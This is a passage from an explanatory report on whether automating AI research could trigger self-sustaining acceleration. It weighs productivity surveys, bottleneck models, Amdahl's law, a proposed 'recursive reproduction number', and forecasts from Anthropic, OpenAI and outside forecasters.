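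Other evidence, however, makes it less likely that AI meets the thresholds. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than the threefold yearly rate used in the calculation, each unit of effort is producing less, and the threshold should be higher. If effort grew ninefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would be about 31%.

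An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% estimate is a reason to doubt that such an acceleration has already begun, but it is not a forecast.

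### What hard bottlenecks would do to the feedback

Hard bottlenecks weaken the feedback because they limit how much a better model can speed up research. In the example project with b = 0.2 and p = 0.08, the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 5.4. Each new model would add less than the last, until progress depended almost entirely on people solving the remaining bottlenecks.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit for algorithms. Suppose that training needs two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and A₂ that of the other, overall efficiency A is given by

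1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

However large A₂ becomes, A can't exceed A₁. AI can still cause a "growth spurt", a burst of acceleration that ends when the neglected process becomes the bottleneck. A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

Learning to solve hard bottlenecks could cause such a spurt. In the example project, raising p from 0.08 to 0.78 with s = 10 makes research 1.9 times as fast. If models made that improvement within about four points on the capabilities index, that alone would pass the 15% threshold. This could happen only once, because with the bottlenecks solved, the project would run ten times as fast, and AI would have to become faster at everything else to gain more.

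It is hard to tell from test scores whether models are on the verge of such a jump. Cunningham and colleagues describe results on AI research benchmarks as mixed. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging. The evidence they cite for this dates from April 2026, before Astra's much higher score on the Debugging Evaluation.

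Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about the strength of the feedback. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that it could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas if AI automates AI research. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, and a laboratory whose people still have to rescue stuck projects hasn't fully automated its research.

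The current pace of progress doesn't settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. This compounding can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because a laboratory is buying more chips.

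### The laboratories' faster forecasts

Anthropic argues that gains will compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. It says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude now excels at this. People could then spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work.

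By Amdahl's law, the work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster research can go. If setting direction is 5% of the original work and AI can't help with it, research can run at most 20 times as fast. Anthropic imagines a future in which people still set directions and judge results, yet a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would require the human part to shrink to 1% or 0.1% of the original work. Hard bottlenecks that AI can't solve count towards the same limit, because "seeing what breaks" is easy only when the cause is easy to find.

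Anthropic's stronger argument is that Claude's judgment is improving as well. Its researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions where a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, for example while dealing with a training run that kept crashing. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

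Cunningham and colleagues count this result among the best evidence for acceleration. It shows that newer models are getting better at a skill that matters for stuck projects. But Anthropic chose moments where the person's decision left room for improvement, so 64% doesn't mean Claude usually has better judgment than a researcher. A fair comparison would also need moments where the person was right and the model might have suggested something worse.

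Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in task length continues. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

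Forecasters outside the companies were more cautious in August 2025, when METR published a pilot study on whether effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8%. Those forecasts are from the month GPT-5 scored 2% on OPQA, long before agents ran for more hours than OpenAI's researchers worked, so the same people might well give higher numbers now.
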